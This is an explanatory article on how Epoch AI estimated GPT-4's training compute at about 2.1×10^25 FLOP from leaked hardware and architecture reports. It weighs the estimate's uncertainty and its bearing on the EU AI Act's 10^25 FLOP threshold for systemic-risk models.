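# Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute

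## What training compute is and what OpenAI has disclosed about GPT-4

Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1×10^25 floating-point operations to train GPT-4, the language model it released in March 2023. OpenAI has never published a figure. Epoch based its estimate on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the training run, and others have since used it as a reference point for counting and forecasting large training runs.

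Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in a model's final training run, excluding earlier experiments. Each operation is a single addition or multiplication. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), but many writers use "FLOPs" or "FLOPS" for either the number of operations or the speed. Nvidia's A100, the chip OpenAI reportedly used to train GPT-4, has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers.

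One A100 GPU running nonstop at full speed would take about 2,100 years to perform 2.1×10^25 FLOP. If all eight billion people on Earth each did one calculation per second, they would take about 80 million years.

Researchers track training compute mostly because it helps predict a model's performance and, roughly, its cost. A language model learns by guessing the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text, and its average error falls smoothly enough as compute increases that developers use the trend to plan expensive training runs. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) puts the cost of a 10^23 FLOP run at hundreds of thousands of dollars. At that rate, a run 200 times larger would cost at least tens of millions. Governments have also used compute thresholds in regulation, including the US executive order on AI of that period and the EU AI Act, which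 set its threshold at 10^25 FLOP.

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. The largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5×10^26 FLOP, roughly 24 times its estimate for GPT-4.

### What OpenAI has published

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes GPT-4 as a Transformer, the standard neural-network design for language models, pretrained on public and licensed data and then fine-tuned with human feedback. OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It said it planned to share further details with outside parties who could advise it on weighing those concerns against the scientific value of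 openness.

Compute does appear in the report, in a form that is no use for this purpose. Shortly after the GPT-4 run began, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss, meaning its average prediction error, on code from the company's own codebase that it had kept out of the training data. It fitted a curve to smaller models, which had used 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute, and extended the curve upward:

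L(C) = aC^b + c

L is the loss, C is the compute, and c is the part of the error that no amount of compute removes. The prediction was accurate. But OpenAI drew the chart in units of GPT-4's compute, with the full run at 1 and every other run at a fraction of it. The chart shows that one model took a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, but not how many FLOP either of them took. An absolute figure for any one of the small runs would have let readers calculate GPT-4's compute, and OpenAI published none.

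*OpenAI* (2024), the GPT-4 entry in a transparency index from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, gave OpenAI zero for compute, development time, energy, data size, and the type and amount of hardware. Even a compute figure to one significant digit would have earned the compute point. On hardware, OpenAI got credit only for identifying the owner, Microsoft Azure.

OpenAI disclosed somewhat more in November 2026, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), which gives the pretraining loss of the company's models going back to GPT-3.5. OpenAI scored 13 models on a fixed set of held-out text from its codebase, according to Cotra and Denain's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), written for the evaluation group METR. Their losses fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models, according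 to Stanciuc's *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026).

These scores are log-perplexities. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate them. Each score is the average, over all tokens in the test text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A score of 0.99 therefore means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 37%, and a score of 0.8 means about 45%.

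None of this includes a compute figure for GPT-4. OpenAI plotted loss against release date and did not show FLOP. Raschka praised the disclosure as rare transparency but wanted the same plot with training FLOP on the x-axis.

The disclosure involved the same two considerations as in 2023, competition and safety. Pachocki concedes that the numbers give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but argues that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighs this. Safety, which had been a reason to withhold details of GPT-4, was now a reason to publish, at least for loss figures.

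In principle, an outsider who knew the constants a, b and c in the 2023 curve could calculate the compute C from the loss L, but OpenAI did not publish those constants in absolute units. Even with them, the curve would hold only for models that OpenAI trained in the same way. Better data or a better algorithm lets a developer reach the same loss with less compute, and OpenAI has had years to find both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss despite being almost three years apart, but the two runs may still have differed in size. Cotra and Denain find that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025, but the curve alone does not show how much of that came from bigger runs and how much from more efficient ones.

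Developers split text into tokens in different ways, which changes the scores, and OpenAI switched methods between GPT-4 and its successor, GPT-4o. Mowshowitz relays a concern that the chart may not correct for this switch, and notes that OpenAI admits the held-out dataset is small.

An outsider does get the order and rough spacing of one company's base models on one kind of text, which is real but partial information about capability. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems and act as an assistant. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026).

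Kaplan's post was Anthropic's reply to Pachocki and included its own loss curve. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, went further and wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had each taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, in many cases far less, and that people tend to overestimate the compute behind them. 机器之心's Chinese-language report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) includes the statement. This upper bound doesn't give a figure for any one model, but OpenAI has published no comparable bound in FLOP for GPT-4. McCandlish's remark about overestimates is also worth keeping in mind with any outside estimate, including Epoch's.

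### Epoch AI's database and what it counts

Epoch keeps a public database of AI models. Epoch AI's *Records* explains that each entry has bibliographic details and training details such as compute, parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and dataset size. Entries also have notes on the evidence and on how confident Epoch is in it. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* requires reliable documentation that a model exists and matters to the field, and the model must have a component that learns and have actually been trained, not just designed. Epoch marks some entries as notable, for instance because a model has more than 5,000 citations or cost a great deal to train.

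In April 2024, Rahman and colleagues published a list of 81 models above 10^23 FLOP, the largest of which were GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. OpenAI had withheld GPT-4's compute, but second-hand reporting provided enough information to include it. Falcon-180B, then the largest model available to download, used 3.8×10^24 FLOP, about a fifth of GPT-4's compute. A separate table listed 86 more models that might have passed 10^23 FLOP but lacked the details to confirm it. Epoch had too little information to put some prominent models, including Anthropic's Claude 3, on the main list. Rahman and colleagues urged developers to report their compute.

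Epoch AI's *Estimation* counts a model's pretraining as training compute, along with the pretraining of any earlier model that the developer used as a component. Fine-tuning goes in a separate column. A combined multiply-and-add counts as two FLOP, even though chips often perform it as one step.

Epoch does not adjust its count of operations for precision. An operation on 16-bit numbers counts the same as one on 32-bit numbers, although the 32-bit operation handles more digits and takes more hardware. Precision still matters to the calculation, because the same chip has different peak speeds for different number formats.

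The estimate of 2.1×10^25 FLOP excludes experiments, so it does not cover all the compute OpenAI used to develop GPT-4. According to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), AI companies use most of their research and development compute on work other than the final run, such as testing ideas at various scales, generating synthetic data, and training models that they never release.

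### Three ways to estimate training compute

When a developer reports a model's training compute, Epoch records that figure. Otherwise, Epoch has three methods of estimating it, and which ones it can use depends on what the developer has revealed.

The first goes through the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × training time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful training work. Chips spend much of a large run waiting for data to arrive from memory or from other chips, and Epoch AI gives 30–50% as the typical range. Its worked example is ImageGPT, an image-generating model that OpenAI released in 2020. OpenAI stated at the time that the large version had taken roughly 2,500 V100-days, the V100 being an Nvidia chip from the generation before the A100. (This is exactly the sort of detail it declined to give for GPT-4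 three years later.) OpenAI did not specify the number format, so Epoch assumes 16-bit, for which the V100 has a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP/s. It also assumes 30% utilisation. A day has 86,400 seconds, so:

2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 125×10^12 FLOP/s × 0.3 = 8.1×10^21 FLOP

At 50% utilisation the answer would be 1.35×10^22, two thirds higher, which is a tolerable error in this field. Uncertainty about the number format can cause a larger error. Epoch AI cites MedBERT, a medical language model whose developers reported a week of training on one V100 but didn't report the number format or whether they had used the chip's specialised matrix circuits. Those omissions alone could change the result by a factor of four.

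The second method ignores the chips and counts the operations that the model's design requires. For a standard language model this comes down to a short formula:

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Each parameter requires about two FLOP per token when the model makes its prediction, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more, for a total of about six. If the developer passes over the same data several times, the tokens are counted again in each pass. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token goes through only some of the parameters, so the formula includes only those active parameters.

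Epoch also calculates training compute layer by layer for the original Transformer, from the 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need*. Prediction took about 3.1×10^8 FLOP per token. Training ran for 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens each, and tripling the prediction compute to include the corrections gives about 7×10^18 FLOP, roughly a three-millionth of the GPT-4 estimate. The short formula, with the model's 213 million parameters, gives 9.6×10^18 FLOP. This is higher largely because the formula counts computation for the embedding tables, which the model only uses for lookups. The error shrinks in large models, where such tables are a small part of the whole.

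Epoch uses the third method, benchmark imputation, when a developer has disclosed almost nothing. It collects models with known compute and known test scores, fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute for each test, and uses the curves to estimate how much compute a model would have needed to get its scores. It checks the result by holding out some of the scores, and combines it with whatever it knows about the developer's computing resources. The method overestimates compute when a developer has unusually efficient methods and gets high scores from little compute. For leading models from 2024, Epoch therefore fitted the curves only to models at least about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It also warns against using these estimates to study how scores depend on compute, since that would be circular.

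Epoch AI prefers to estimate training compute by counting operations, because the alternative, which uses hardware and training time, usually requires a guess about utilisation. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and the amount of training data, so Epoch has no official figures for the count. It instead uses second-hand reports to roughly estimate the hardware and training time, and labels the result "Speculative", the least certain of its three confidence grades.

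## How the estimate is built and how uncertain it is

Nvidia publishes the A100's peak speed, but the other inputs to Epoch's hardware calculation, including the chip count and the training time, have no official source. Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2025), in *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising*, multiplied the chip count in Epoch's database by the training time and got 57 million A100-hours for GPT-4, which is exactly 25,000 chips running day and night for 95 days. Both numbers fit a report that SemiAnalysis, a newsletter about the chip industry, published on 10 July 2023, four months after GPT-4's release.

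### The SemiAnalysis report

Patel and Wong (2023) wrote in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* that they had gathered their information "from many sources". The article is partly paywalled, and the free part does not name these sources or give a chip count or training time. It does state that GPT-4 has more than a trillion parameters but uses only some of them for each token, and that OpenAI had wanted to scale up 100-fold from GPT-3.

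The detailed figures circulate in reposts. A Twitter user posted a long summary and later deleted it, but Thompson (2023) reproduced the text in a running page of notes on GPT-4, under the date 11 July. Thompson credits the deleted post, not SemiAnalysis. However, the text covers the subjects Patel and Wong had promised their subscribers, and SemiAnalysis later published the same compute total on its own site.

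According to this text, OpenAI used about 2.15×10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, running about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days at 32% to 36% utilisation. The text attributes the low utilisation partly to "an absurd number of failures" that forced OpenAI to restart from saved copies of the partially trained model.

The repost includes the poster's own guesses, such as that OpenAI had collected college textbooks by hand. It also has a unit error, giving GPT-4's compute per generated token as about 560 trillion FLOP when the parameter count beside it implies 560 billion. Thompson's one-line summary lists 15 experts (the separate blocks of a mixture-of-experts model) of 120 billion parameters each, but the text below it lists 16 of 111 billion. These problems don't change the compute total, but they are a reason not to rely on the exact digits.

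### When the figure first appeared

The estimate of 2.1×10^25 FLOP may be older than the SemiAnalysis report. The Metaculus forecasting question *When will a Chinese AI Lab train a model* (2023) opened on 30 May 2023 and concerns models trained with at least 2.1×10^24 FLOP, which its title equates with about 10% of GPT-4. Unless someone edited the title later, the estimate was circulating six weeks before Patel and Wong published. The count of 25,000 A100s may also have come from elsewhere, since online commentators credited it to a JP Morgan note.

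Metaculus accepted the figure of 2.1×10^25 on 23 October 2023, when it resolved the question *How many FLOPS will be used to train GPT-4* (Tamay, 2022). Forecasters had expected 1.3×10^25, which was fairly close given that the question opened 14 months before the model came out. However, Metaculus resolved another question about the same quantity, *If GPT-4 is announced before 2025, how many petaFLOPs will be used* (Barnett, 2022), as "Ambiguous" on 1 January 2025.

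Epoch's estimate has barely changed. *Training compute of frontier AI models* (Epoch AI, May 2024) gives 2×10^25 FLOP, and Epoch's later list of models above 10^25 FLOP gives 2.1×10^25, a difference of rounding. *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, December 2025) still uses the compute and training time for GPT-4 from Epoch's database. That training time, 95 days, is the midpoint of the range in the leaked text, so the current database entry probably draws on the leak, whatever Epoch's original source was.

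### The hardware calculation

With the midpoints of the leaked ranges, the sum is:

25,000 chips × 312×10^12 FLOP/s × 0.34 × 95 days × 86,400 seconds = 2.2×10^25 FLOP

Epoch's slightly lower 2.1×10^25 corresponds to a utilisation of about 33%.

Utilisation is the hardest input for outsiders to check, so the rows below show how the estimate changes with it. They all assume 25,000 A100s.

| Days | Utilisation | Where the utilisation comes from | Training compute (FLOP) |
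|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 32% | Low end of the leaked range | 1.9×10^25 |
| 100 | 36% | High end of the leaked range | 2.4×10^25 |
| 95 | 27% | Typical value in Morand and colleagues' analysis of Epoch's database | 1.7×10^25 |
| 95 | 30% | Low end of Epoch's usual range for large runs | 1.9×10^25 |
| 95 | 50% | High end of Epoch's usual range | 3.2×10^25 |

Other developers had achieved a utilisation above 36%. Google reached 46.2% with PaLM, an earlier language model trained on 6,144 of its own chips, according to SemiAnalysis' *The AI Brick Wall*. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) reports 48% for the open model BLOOM, which was trained on A100s. But BLOOM's cluster had only 384 chips, and one or two failed each week. At the same rate, a cluster of 25,000 would have roughly 9 to 19 failures a day. A utilisation in the low to mid thirties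 is therefore believable for a run of this size in 2022.

The training time of 90 to 100 days also appears consistent with the reported dates. Cottier and colleagues, citing OpenAI's technical report, say training ended in August 2022. A run of that length would have started in April or May. Thompson lists May 2022 as the start but gives no source, so only the end date comes from OpenAI.

### Counting operations from the same leak

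The leaked text also describes the model in enough detail to count the operations used in training. GPT-4 reportedly has 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, and each token uses two of them plus about 55 billion shared parameters. The model therefore has about 1.8 trillion parameters in total, of which about 280 billion are active for each token. OpenAI reportedly trained it on about 13 trillion tokens, counting two passes over the text and four over the code.

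6 × 280×10^9 active parameters × 13×10^12 tokens = 2.2×10^25 FLOP

The two calculations agree to within 1%, but both sets of inputs come from the same text. Whoever compiled it could have made the numbers fit, without any dishonesty, by using some of them to work out the others. The agreement would be strong evidence for the total if different people had independently leaked the chip count and the model's design.

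SemiAnalysis probably calculated the operation count from parameters and tokens and then worked out what utilisation the hardware must have had, rather than getting the utilisation from someone who had seen OpenAI's logs. Running at full speed, 25,000 A100s could do 6.7×10^25 FLOP in 100 days and 6.1×10^25 in 90. Dividing the operation count by these two numbers gives 32% and 36%, which are the ends of the leaked utilisation range. If the utilisation was calculated this way, the hardware calculation just returns the operation count that went into it, and Epoch's estimate, if it borrowed the utilisation, also depends on the leaked parameter and token counts.

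The agreement shows that the leaked model and the leaked cluster are roughly consistent with each other. A model ten times too large for the cluster would imply utilisation of over 300%, which is impossible, and one ten times too small would imply about 3%, which no developer would accept for three months. But this check rules out only large mismatches, and it would miss an error that affected both sides of the comparison equally.

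The operation count also depends on what one includes. Thompson's own summary, separate from the leaked text, includes an estimate of 16 trillion tokens, which would raise the result to 2.7×10^25 FLOP. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on another 2 trillion tokens afterwards to teach it to handle images. If each of those tokens used the same 280 billion parameters, this stage would have added about 3.4×10^24 FLOP, or 15%. The leaked text describes this stage as fine-tuning, which Epoch records separately.

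### Fewer chips, same total

SemiAnalysis returned to the subject on 17 June 2024, this time in the free part of an article, *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024). The article repeats the total of about 2.15×10^25 FLOP and the 90 to 100 days, but says OpenAI used about 20,000 A100s instead of 25,000. The lower chip count isn't a typo, because it fits the peak speed the article gives for the cluster, 6.28×10^18 FLOP/s.

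With a fifth fewer chips and the same total compute, utilisation would have to be higher, at about 42% for 95 days of training and 40% to 44% across the range of training times. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier account of constant failures. It is also slightly above the 40% that Patel and Nishball report for 16-bit training of trillion-parameter models on the H100, the A100's successor, after AI companies had had two more years to improve their methods.

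Perhaps the cluster had 25,000 chips and only 20,000 were working on the model at any one time, or perhaps SemiAnalysis had got better information. Either way, SemiAnalysis's total stayed the same when its chip count changed, which again suggests that it had not calculated the total from the hardware. Epoch's estimate does depend on the hardware, and would be about 1.7×10^25 FLOP with 20,000 chips and everything else unchanged.

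Patel co-wrote both articles, so the second one is a revision by the original source. It can't count as confirmation from someone else.

### Checks against other models

The best-known outside clue comes from Inflection, an AI company that said it had trained its Inflection-2.5 model with 40% of GPT-4's compute. Taking 40% of Epoch AI's estimate gives 8.4×10^24 FLOP for Inflection-2.5. But Inflection had reported 10^25 FLOP for the previous model, Inflection-2, and Inflection-2.5 did better across a range of benchmarks. Epoch AI therefore assumes that Inflection-2.5 took at least 10^25 FLOP. If that assumption and the 40% figure are both right, GPT-4 took at least 2.5×10^25 FLOP.

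Epoch did not raise its GPT-4 figure in response. Its list has 1.0×10^25 for Inflection-2.5 and 2.1×10^25 for GPT-4, a ratio of 48%.

It is unclear how Inflection would have known GPT-4's compute. It may have used the same leaked total as everyone else, in which case the 40% figure would help estimate the compute of Inflection's model but not GPT-4's. The assumption about Inflection-2.5 is also open to doubt, because Inflection may have had better data or methods by then. Rounding could also account for much of the 16% discrepancy. The Inflection evidence favors a somewhat higher number for GPT-4, but not by enough to replace the estimate.

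Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a useful comparison because its training compute is known much more precisely. Epoch estimates it at 3.8×10^25 FLOP from the parameter count and dataset size, and rates this estimate "High-precision". That is 1.8 times the GPT-4 estimate. Patel and Nishball put Llama in the same class of ability as GPT-4, and say that models with as much compute or more had not gone further because their architecture was inferior. Llama uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model can usually reach the same performance with less compute. But Meta trained Llama later and could use newer methods. These two differences have opposite effects on the comparison, and nobody outside OpenAI can say how large the effects are. The comparison makes 2×10^25 FLOP look reasonable for a model of GPT-4's ability, but 1×10^25 or 4×10^25 would look reasonable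 too.

According to Epoch's list, the training compute of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus is known to be similar to GPT-4's. Epoch estimates it at 1.6×10^25 FLOP by benchmark imputation. When Epoch tried this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size would put the true figure for Claude 3 Opus as low as 0.7×10^25 FLOP or as high as 3.5×10^25 FLOP.

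The last check uses the trend in compute over time. OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in May 2020, with about 3×10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI extended this forward to March 2023 and got 1×10^25 FLOP if the compute used in the largest training runs grew fourfold a year, and 3×10^25 if it grew fivefold. The GPT-4 estimate falls between these figures, but it is also one of the data points behind the growth rates, so the test is partly circular. Using only data from before GPT-3, Epoch found growth rates between threefold and sevenfold a year, which would put GPT-4 between about 0.6 and 7×10^25 FLOP. According to Patel and Wong, OpenAI wanted a 100-fold increase over GPT-3. If that meant compute, the target would be 3×10^25 FLOP. On Epoch's figures, the actual increase was 70-fold.

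None of these rough checks contradicts the estimate. They would have revealed a tenfold error, but they can't distinguish 1.5×10^25 FLOP from 3×10^25 FLOP.

### Epoch's two labels

Epoch AI grades its GPT-4 estimate "Speculative", the least certain of its three grades. According to its documentation, this means a 90% interval that extends a factor of about 31 either way, compared with 10 for "Likely" and 3 for "Confident". On its database graphs, Epoch AI puts a small question mark beside speculative models to warn readers against treating the data as very precise, and mentions leaked sources as one reason for the grade.

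Taken literally, a factor of 31 puts GPT-4's training compute between 7×10^23 and 6.5×10^26 FLOP. The bottom of this range is about twice the compute of GPT-3. The top is higher than the largest training run that Epoch knows of. It is also more than 25,000 A100s could have done, since they would need over two and a half years at full speed, and Nvidia had released the chip only 27 months before GPT-4 finished training.

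In the list of models above 10^25 FLOP, however, Epoch labels GPT-4 "Low-precision". The list has its own three labels, "High-precision", "Low-precision" and "Speculative", and its use of "Speculative" differs from the documentation's. In the list, Epoch mostly uses that label for models such as OpenAI's o1, which it judges probably passed 10^25 FLOP but for which it gives no number.

The list gives no error range for "Low-precision", but other entries with the same label give a rough idea of how large the error could be. Epoch estimates 3.4×10^25 FLOP for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a range from 1.1×10^25 to 1.0×10^26, or about a factor of 3 either way. Several other low-precision entries come from benchmark imputation, where the 90% interval for the size of the error ran from a factor of 1.1 to 5.

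The gap between 3 or 5 and 31 may exist partly because a grade in the database covers a model's compute, parameters and dataset size together, and reflects whichever is least certain. But for GPT-4 the documentation specifically mentions the compute estimate and its second-hand sources. Epoch classes estimates as "Speculative" when they rest almost entirely on credible ranges for things the developer never reported, such as hardware and training time. The factor of 31 applies to the whole class, and Epoch did not derive it from the range of plausible chip counts and training times for GPT-4.

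If the reported hardware is correct, 20,000 to 25,000 A100s running for 90 to 100 days at Epoch's usual 30% to 50% utilisation give a narrower range of 1.5 to 3.4×10^25 FLOP. Cottier and colleagues are more cautious, treating chip-hours for AI models in general as accurate to within a factor of 3. Applied to Epoch's figure, that factor gives a range of 0.7 to 6.3×10^25 FLOP.

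## The estimate and the EU AI Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold

The EU AI Act imposes its strictest obligations on general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Epoch estimates that GPT-4's training compute exceeded this threshold, but if the estimate is too high by a factor of three, the true figure is below it.

### How the rule works

The EU AI Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold applies to general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies can build into their own products. Under Article 51(2), a model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models (European Commission, *Article 51*, text in force). Such a model counts as a systemic-risk model, and its provider must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.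 Fines can reach 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers allocate chips long before a large run begins, so the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell them to estimate the total compute before they start training. The notification should include the compute to two significant figures (the Commission's example is 2.3×10^25 FLOP) and an explanation of how the provider estimated it. OpenAI has not published a compute figure for GPT-4 or an explanation of how it would estimate one.

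The provider can contest the presumption by arguing that the model is not among the most advanced, for instance with benchmark results. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the duties still apply while the Commission decides. The Commission will not accept the argument that a model is safe because of safeguards the provider has added. It considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, and it treats "most advanced" as a standard that can change. A company that trained a model of GPT-4's size and ability today would therefore have to notify the Commission, but might have a good case for an exemption.

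The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, using criteria such as the number of users and the model's access to tools. A provider can ask for a reassessment after six months.

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. It can do this through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, without repeating the full legislative process.

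These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, with special rules for models already on the market. GPT-4 came out more than two years earlier, so comparing it with the threshold is useful mostly for showing what kinds of models the threshold covers.

### What counts as training compute

Recital 111 of the EU AI Act includes all computation meant to improve a model's capabilities before release, such as pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. Epoch's estimate leaves out fine-tuning. Adding GPT-4's reported image training would bring the estimate to about 2.4×10^25 FLOP.

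The European Commission's guidelines treat everything the provider does to a model after the main pretraining run starts as part of the same model. A provider whose model is initially below 10^25 FLOP must keep counting its training compute, because later training could bring the total above the threshold. The guidelines' annex describes the same two approaches to estimating the total that Epoch prefers, one based on hardware and the other on the model's architecture.

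A different rule applies to companies that modify another company's model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, such a company itself becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For GPT-4, a third of Epoch's estimate is 7×10^24 FLOP, nearly twice the compute used to train Falcon-180B. Few companies that fine-tune someone else's model will use close to that much.

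### How negotiators arrived at 10^25

The European Parliament's position of June 2023 put duties on all "foundation models", as they were then called, regardless of their risk category (Taylor Wessing, *AI Act at risk*, 2023). That October, Parliament's negotiator Dragoș Tudorache said that any definition would include models such as ChatGPT, because ChatGPT was "at the top of the food chain". Euronews (2023) reported that he and his colleagues were still looking for technical criteria.

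*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis written shortly after the deal, reports that compute entered the negotiations late. In July 2023, a prominent paper on frontier AI regulation had suggested 10^26 FLOP as an example of a simple rule. The thresholds under discussion in Brussels ranged from 10^21 to 10^26 FLOP, according to the analysis, which cites The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023).

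The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, wrote this memo for policymakers just before the final talks and recommended binding requirements from 10^24 FLOP. It counted eight models trained with between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP and only two trained with more, one from OpenAI and one, still to be confirmed, from Inflection. A threshold of 10^24 would therefore have covered about five times as many models as a threshold of 10^25.

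A *GPAI Compromise proposal* (2023), whose file name is dated 6 December, already contains the 10^25 FLOP presumption in almost its final form. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) relayed news of the proposal the next day, and negotiators reached a political agreement on 8 December.

The Commission then gave two different accounts of the threshold. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a question-and-answer document dated 11 December 2023, it wrote that the threshold "captures the currently most advanced GPAI models", and named GPT-4 and "likely" Google DeepMind's Gemini. TechCrunch's *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time* reports that, at a press briefing the same day, an official said the Commission had picked the number to capture current frontier models, but would not confirm that GPT-4 or Gemini was above it.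 The official explained that none of these models had an official compute figure and that the companies would have to measure for themselves. The Commission also said lawmakers had not discussed whether the threshold would apply to existing models. Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply with strictest AI Act* gives a similar account of the briefing.

It is documented that the Commission wanted the threshold to cover models of GPT-4's class. It is less clear whether anyone at the negotiations compared it with an estimate of GPT-4's training compute, since the Commission denied that the subject came up.

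No documentation shows that negotiators relied on Epoch's figure. The Commission's December 2023 explanation of the threshold does not mention Epoch. Its later question-and-answer document cites Epoch only for the cost of a 10^25 FLOP run, and the cited research dates from 2024, after the deal. The closest link is The Future Society's memo, which puts GPT-4 at 2.1×10^25 FLOP and has Epoch's database among its sources. The memo shows that the figure was circulating among people trying to influence the talks.

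The claim that negotiators relied on the same reports as Epoch is also undocumented, but more plausible. One of The Future Society's tables lists 2.15×10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, the leaked total, and assumes 25,000 A100s. The Commission official told journalists that many people writing in the scientific literature associated such numbers with the most advanced models. Because OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's training compute, much of the public information about it in late 2023 came from the same leak.

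To choose between powers of ten, negotiators would only have needed to believe that GPT-4 was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and the next most advanced models with less. An estimate of 1.5×10^25 or 6×10^25 would have led to the same choice.

### How thin the margin is

GPT-4's training compute could be below 10^25 FLOP only if at least one of the leaked inputs were badly wrong. If 25,000 A100s ran for 95 days, utilisation would have to be under 16%, about half the reported value, or under 20% with 20,000 chips. Under the method that counts operations, with the reported 280 billion active parameters, OpenAI would have had to train on fewer than 6 trillion tokens, compared with the leaked figure of 13 trillion.

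Errors of that size are possible with second-hand information. A rough estimate of the risk can assume that the error follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, so that an estimate three times too high is as likely as one three times too low. If there is a 90% chance that the true figure is within a factor of 3 of Epoch's, the chance that GPT-4 is below the threshold is about 13%. If the same 90% chance applies to a factor of 31, the literal meaning of Epoch's "Speculative" grade, it is about 36%. The lower figure is more sensible if the hardware reports are broadly right.

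GPT-4 is therefore probably above the 10^25 FLOP threshold, but nobody outside OpenAI and its partners can be sure. The Act addresses this uncertainty by requiring the provider to calculate the training compute.

### How many models the rule catches

Two days after the deal, the law professor Philipp Hacker wrote in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* (2023) that only GPT-4, potentially Gemini and perhaps one or two other models were above 10^25 FLOP. He wanted the Commission to lower the threshold to 10^24 to include models such as GPT-3.5, Claude and Bard, which he thought already showed systemic risks.

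Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expected the opposite problem. In March 2024 he predicted in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* that the EU would have to regulate far more companies and systems than it had anticipated. His argument was about money. Nvidia's H100 can do about 2×10^15 FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers, and he assumed 40% utilisation and a rental price of $2 an hour:

10^25 FLOP ÷ (2×10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 3,600 seconds) = 3.5 million chip-hours, or about $7 million

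He multiplied this by 1.5 to allow for bugs and failed runs, and got $10.4 million. He wrote that many companies had already spent more than that on a training run, and guessed that France's Mistral was one of them. The Commission's estimate was higher, at tens of millions of euros. A well-funded start-up could afford either amount, and the cost of reaching the fixed threshold keeps falling as computation gets cheaper.

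Epoch's list largely supports Clark. By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, from 12 developers, including Mistral, Huawei and Saudi Aramco. It suspected that another 22 were below the threshold but could not confidently rule them out, either because its error ranges crossed 10^25 or because it had too little information to estimate their compute. In late 2024, the European Commission still wrote that "a handful of companies" developed systemic-risk models.

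The list is a poor substitute for a legal register, though. Six of the 33 models have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2×10^25 FLOP, so a small error would change whether they exceed the threshold, and eight have no numerical estimate at all. The list includes Inflection-2 at exactly 1.0×10^25 FLOP, while the Act requires more than that. Epoch searched worldwide, but the Act covers only models that companies place on the EU market. Epoch also leaves out fine-tuned versions of listed models because it expects that the EU will not regulate most of them separately.

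### Whether to move the threshold

France and Germany have since pressed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported revising the threshold and adding a way for providers to rebut it. The Commission planned to brief EU countries that September, and preferred to make any change by delegated act instead of tying it to a broader simplification of EU digital law.

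A higher threshold would better serve the Act's stated purpose of singling out the most advanced models. The largest training run Epoch knows of used about 50 times the current threshold, so a model can now exceed it and still be well behind the frontier. The provider can contest the model's status, but has to prepare a case, which the Commission then has to review.

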